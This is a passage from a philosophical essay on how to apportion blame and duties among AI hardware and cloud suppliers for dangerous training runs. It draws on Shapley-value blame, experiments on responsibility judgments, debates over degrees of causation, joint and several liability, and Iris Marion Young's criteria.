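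Some researchers do use the Shapley value for blame. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do it, concludes that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes. Taken one at a time, hardly any of them is to blame, though the group clearly is. So Friedenberg and Halpern first work out the group's blame from what the fishermen could have achieved together and what it would have cost them:

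group blame = fall in the probability of harm × (K − extra cost) ÷ K

K is a number larger than any of the costs, and it sets how much weight they get. If the group had several options, its blame is calculated from the one that gives the highest blame.

The three memory makers could use this formula to test their excuse that they can't act together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common safety condition would cut the chance of a dangerous run from 90 to 20 percent, and that K is 100. If the makers agreed on the condition among themselves, the antitrust trouble might cost 60, so their blame for not agreeing would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If they lobbied together for a law that imposed it, the cost might be only 20, so their blame for not lobbying would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With these numbers, they are twice as much to blame for doing nothing if they could lobby for the law than if they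 could only make a private agreement.

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, so each maker gets a third of 0.56, or about 0.19. They argue that no other method has a certain set of desirable properties. One is that a party that adds nothing gets no blame, which *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also proves for its own version of the measure. But the usual list of properties also requires the shares to add up to the total, which Zimmerman denies they must. One can accept the figure of 0.56 for the group without dividing it among the makers.

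### How people judge joint contributions

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) studied how people assign responsibility within a team in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*. They asked 40 people about game show contestants who each had to click on a moving dot often enough. Some teams won only if every player succeeded, some won if any player did, and others had mixed rules. One mixed rule required players C and D to both succeed, along with either A or B, which is the same structure as the supplier example.

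Before anyone had played, participants rated how critical a player was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a simple rule that gives 1 to a player the team can't win without and divides 1 equally among players who can stand in for each other. Participants then saw the results and rated how responsible the player was.

The ratings depended on both how important the player was beforehand and how much difference the player made. In one set of games where the player was always indispensable, the average rating out of 100 was 82 or 90 when the player alone decided the outcome, 58 when one teammate's result would also have had to change for the player to decide it, and 48 when two teammates' results would have. In another comparison, between two games where the player was equally far from deciding the outcome, the rating was 66 when the player was indispensable and 25 when the player was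 not. A model that combined both factors fitted the ratings better than either factor did alone (0.90, against 0.77 and 0.67).

In the supplier example, ASML and TSMC each score 1 on both factors and each cloud provider scores 1/2, so people would probably hold the cloud providers less responsible than ASML and TSMC. That is an extrapolation from a harmless game in which all the players wanted the same thing.

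People don't seem to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, either. When Hu and colleagues had participants rate voters whose proposal had passed, each additional yes vote lowered the ratings by only about 0.07 points out of 10. If participants had divided a fixed amount equally, going from three yes votes to five would have cut each voter's share by 40 percent. Engl's *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* (2022) predicts that each person's responsibility shrinks when people can replace each other, but not when they are all necessary. His laboratory experiment supported the theory behind that prediction.

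Acting first doesn't seem to add much responsibility. In *Blame and praise*, an experiment published in 2024, five voters decided in turn how to divide money, and the recipients could then punish or reward them. Recipients mostly responded to how each person had voted and whether the vote was decisive, and didn't hold the first voter more responsible for being first. They also differed a lot, and some assigned almost no responsibility to anyone.

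### Whether causation comes in degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to ask if ASML or TSMC was more of a cause, so that question may not settle how much each contributed.

Bernstein starts from the principle that moral responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but finds two ways to measure what the assassins contribute. If causing a death means supplying the force that kills, an assassin contributes less when it takes two bullets to kill the victim, but if it means that the death depends on what the assassin does, the assassin contributes more. She thinks nothing settles which of the two we mean. She adds that the principle makes responsibility partly a matter of luck, since the assassins can't control how hardy the victim is. A cloud operator's responsibility would likewise depend partly on luck, since its customer might sign up with a second cloud.

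Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, challenges writers on war who say that civilians aren't legitimate targets because they contribute so little to the fighting. She argues that, of two causes, one can be closer to being necessary and the other closer to being sufficient, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that conflicts between principles about degrees of causation don't show that such degrees are an illusion. Utilitarian and Kantian principles conflict about which acts are right, but hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. He also argues that one contributor can be more of a cause than another even when the outcome needs both, a point that applies directly to ASML and TSMC. If Suzy has seven gallons of water and Timmy has three, filling a ten-gallon tank takes both of them,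 but Suzy plainly contributes more.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reply that we can do without degrees of causation. If one factory poured more poison into a lake than another, we can say it caused more pollution without saying it was more of a cause. They imagine that one of them had the idea for their paper, another put in the most hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for some purpose, such as deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions, but no single ranking works for every purpose.

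*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) is the latest defense of degrees of causation, and it relies on psychology. People's graded judgments are consistent across many experiments, and some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so the grades aren't just a sign of doubt. Illari and colleagues see no need for a single correct measure. But they agree with their opponents that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

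That agreement matters more than the dispute for judging suppliers. If one cloud provides 70,000 accelerators and another provides 30,000, an assessor can compare their contributions as easily as Suzy's and Timmy's. An assessor can't compare ASML and TSMC this way, because lithography machines and finished wafers aren't amounts of the same thing. Reporting how hard each company is to replace and what each knew is more informative than saying which was more of a cause.

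### Joint and several liability

Courts often have to make several wrongdoers pay for one injury. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose ASML, TSMC and the two clouds were liable for a $120 million loss, the court split it by their Shapley values, and TSMC couldn't pay. The victims could collect the full amount from ASML, which would have to absorb TSMC's $50 million share. If each company owed only its own share, the victims would lose that $50 million instead.

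*Partial Liability* (Kaiserman 2017) defends the other approach, in which defendants pay only in proportion to how much their wrongdoing contributed to the harm. This protects a minor contributor from paying for everything merely because it is rich. Supporters of joint and several liability reply that if someone has to bear TSMC's share, it should be another wrongdoer, not the victim. Many American states have compromised by limiting joint and several liability, for instance to defendants who bear a large part of the fault.

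No supplier could pay for a catastrophe, so the rule is more useful as a model for preventing one. The public could ask any sufficiently influential supplier to set safety conditions, and that supplier couldn't excuse itself by pointing to others who might do it. It could still complain that the other suppliers had left it with all the work.

### Young's four criteria

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that everyone who takes part in a bad system shares a duty to help change it, whether or not they are to blame. She wrote about clothes made in sweatshops, where millions of people together keep such a system going by following ordinary rules. She thought that assigning blame was often the wrong place to start, and suggested deciding who should do what by looking at power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

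Power means influence over the process. TSMC has it because it can set terms for large accelerators on its own, and Nvidia has it because it decides who gets scarce chips. Privilege means benefiting from the system, and those who benefit most can usually best afford to change. SK Hynix, with its very high profits, could bear the cost of a safety condition more easily than a small data-center developer.

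Interest means having a stake in change. Young included victims among those responsible, because sweatshop workers know the conditions best and have the most to gain from changing them. Everyone exposed to a catastrophe has a stake in preventing it, including the suppliers' own employees. Collective ability means already belonging to a group that can act. Nvidia has this ability through the White House accord, and the memory makers have it because they can legally lobby together.

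Young's criteria can give a duty to a company that deserves little blame. For example, a utility that is legally required to serve its customers can still ask its regulator for a rule. But Young meant her model for injustices without an obvious culprit, and critics of frontier training can point to the labs. Her criteria therefore add to the case against a supplier but don't replace questions of blame. Martha Nussbaum objected that Young separated duty and blame too sharply, since someone who keeps neglecting a duty eventually deserves blame for neglecting it.

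### When the others refuse to act

Bernstein describes five soldiers who must all press their buttons to launch a weapon. They are ordered to fire it at a group of children. Four press their buttons, one doesn't, and the children live. A necessary supplier is in the same position as the soldier who didn't press. The others can't proceed without it, so it can't excuse itself by saying that they would have carried on anyway.

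The soldier's case shows that ASML needn't wait for TSMC or Nvidia to agree before it attaches conditions to its sales. It doesn't follow that ASML must stop selling, because that, unlike the soldier's refusal, would harm many other people.

A cloud operator can't stop a training run alone if its customer has another cloud provider. Like a memory maker, it can still ask for a rule that also binds its rivals. It can also set its own safety condition if the short delay this would cause is worthwhile.

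If TSMC refused to pay its $50 million share of the cost of inspections, ASML should pay the full $100 million and then try to get half of it back from TSMC. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that people needn't do more than their fair share because others do less. That seems right for many burdens, but it is hard to accept when two people find two children drowning in a pond and one of them walks away. The other should save both children if that is easy enough. Inspections meant to prevent a catastrophe are more like the rescue, at least for a company that can afford them.
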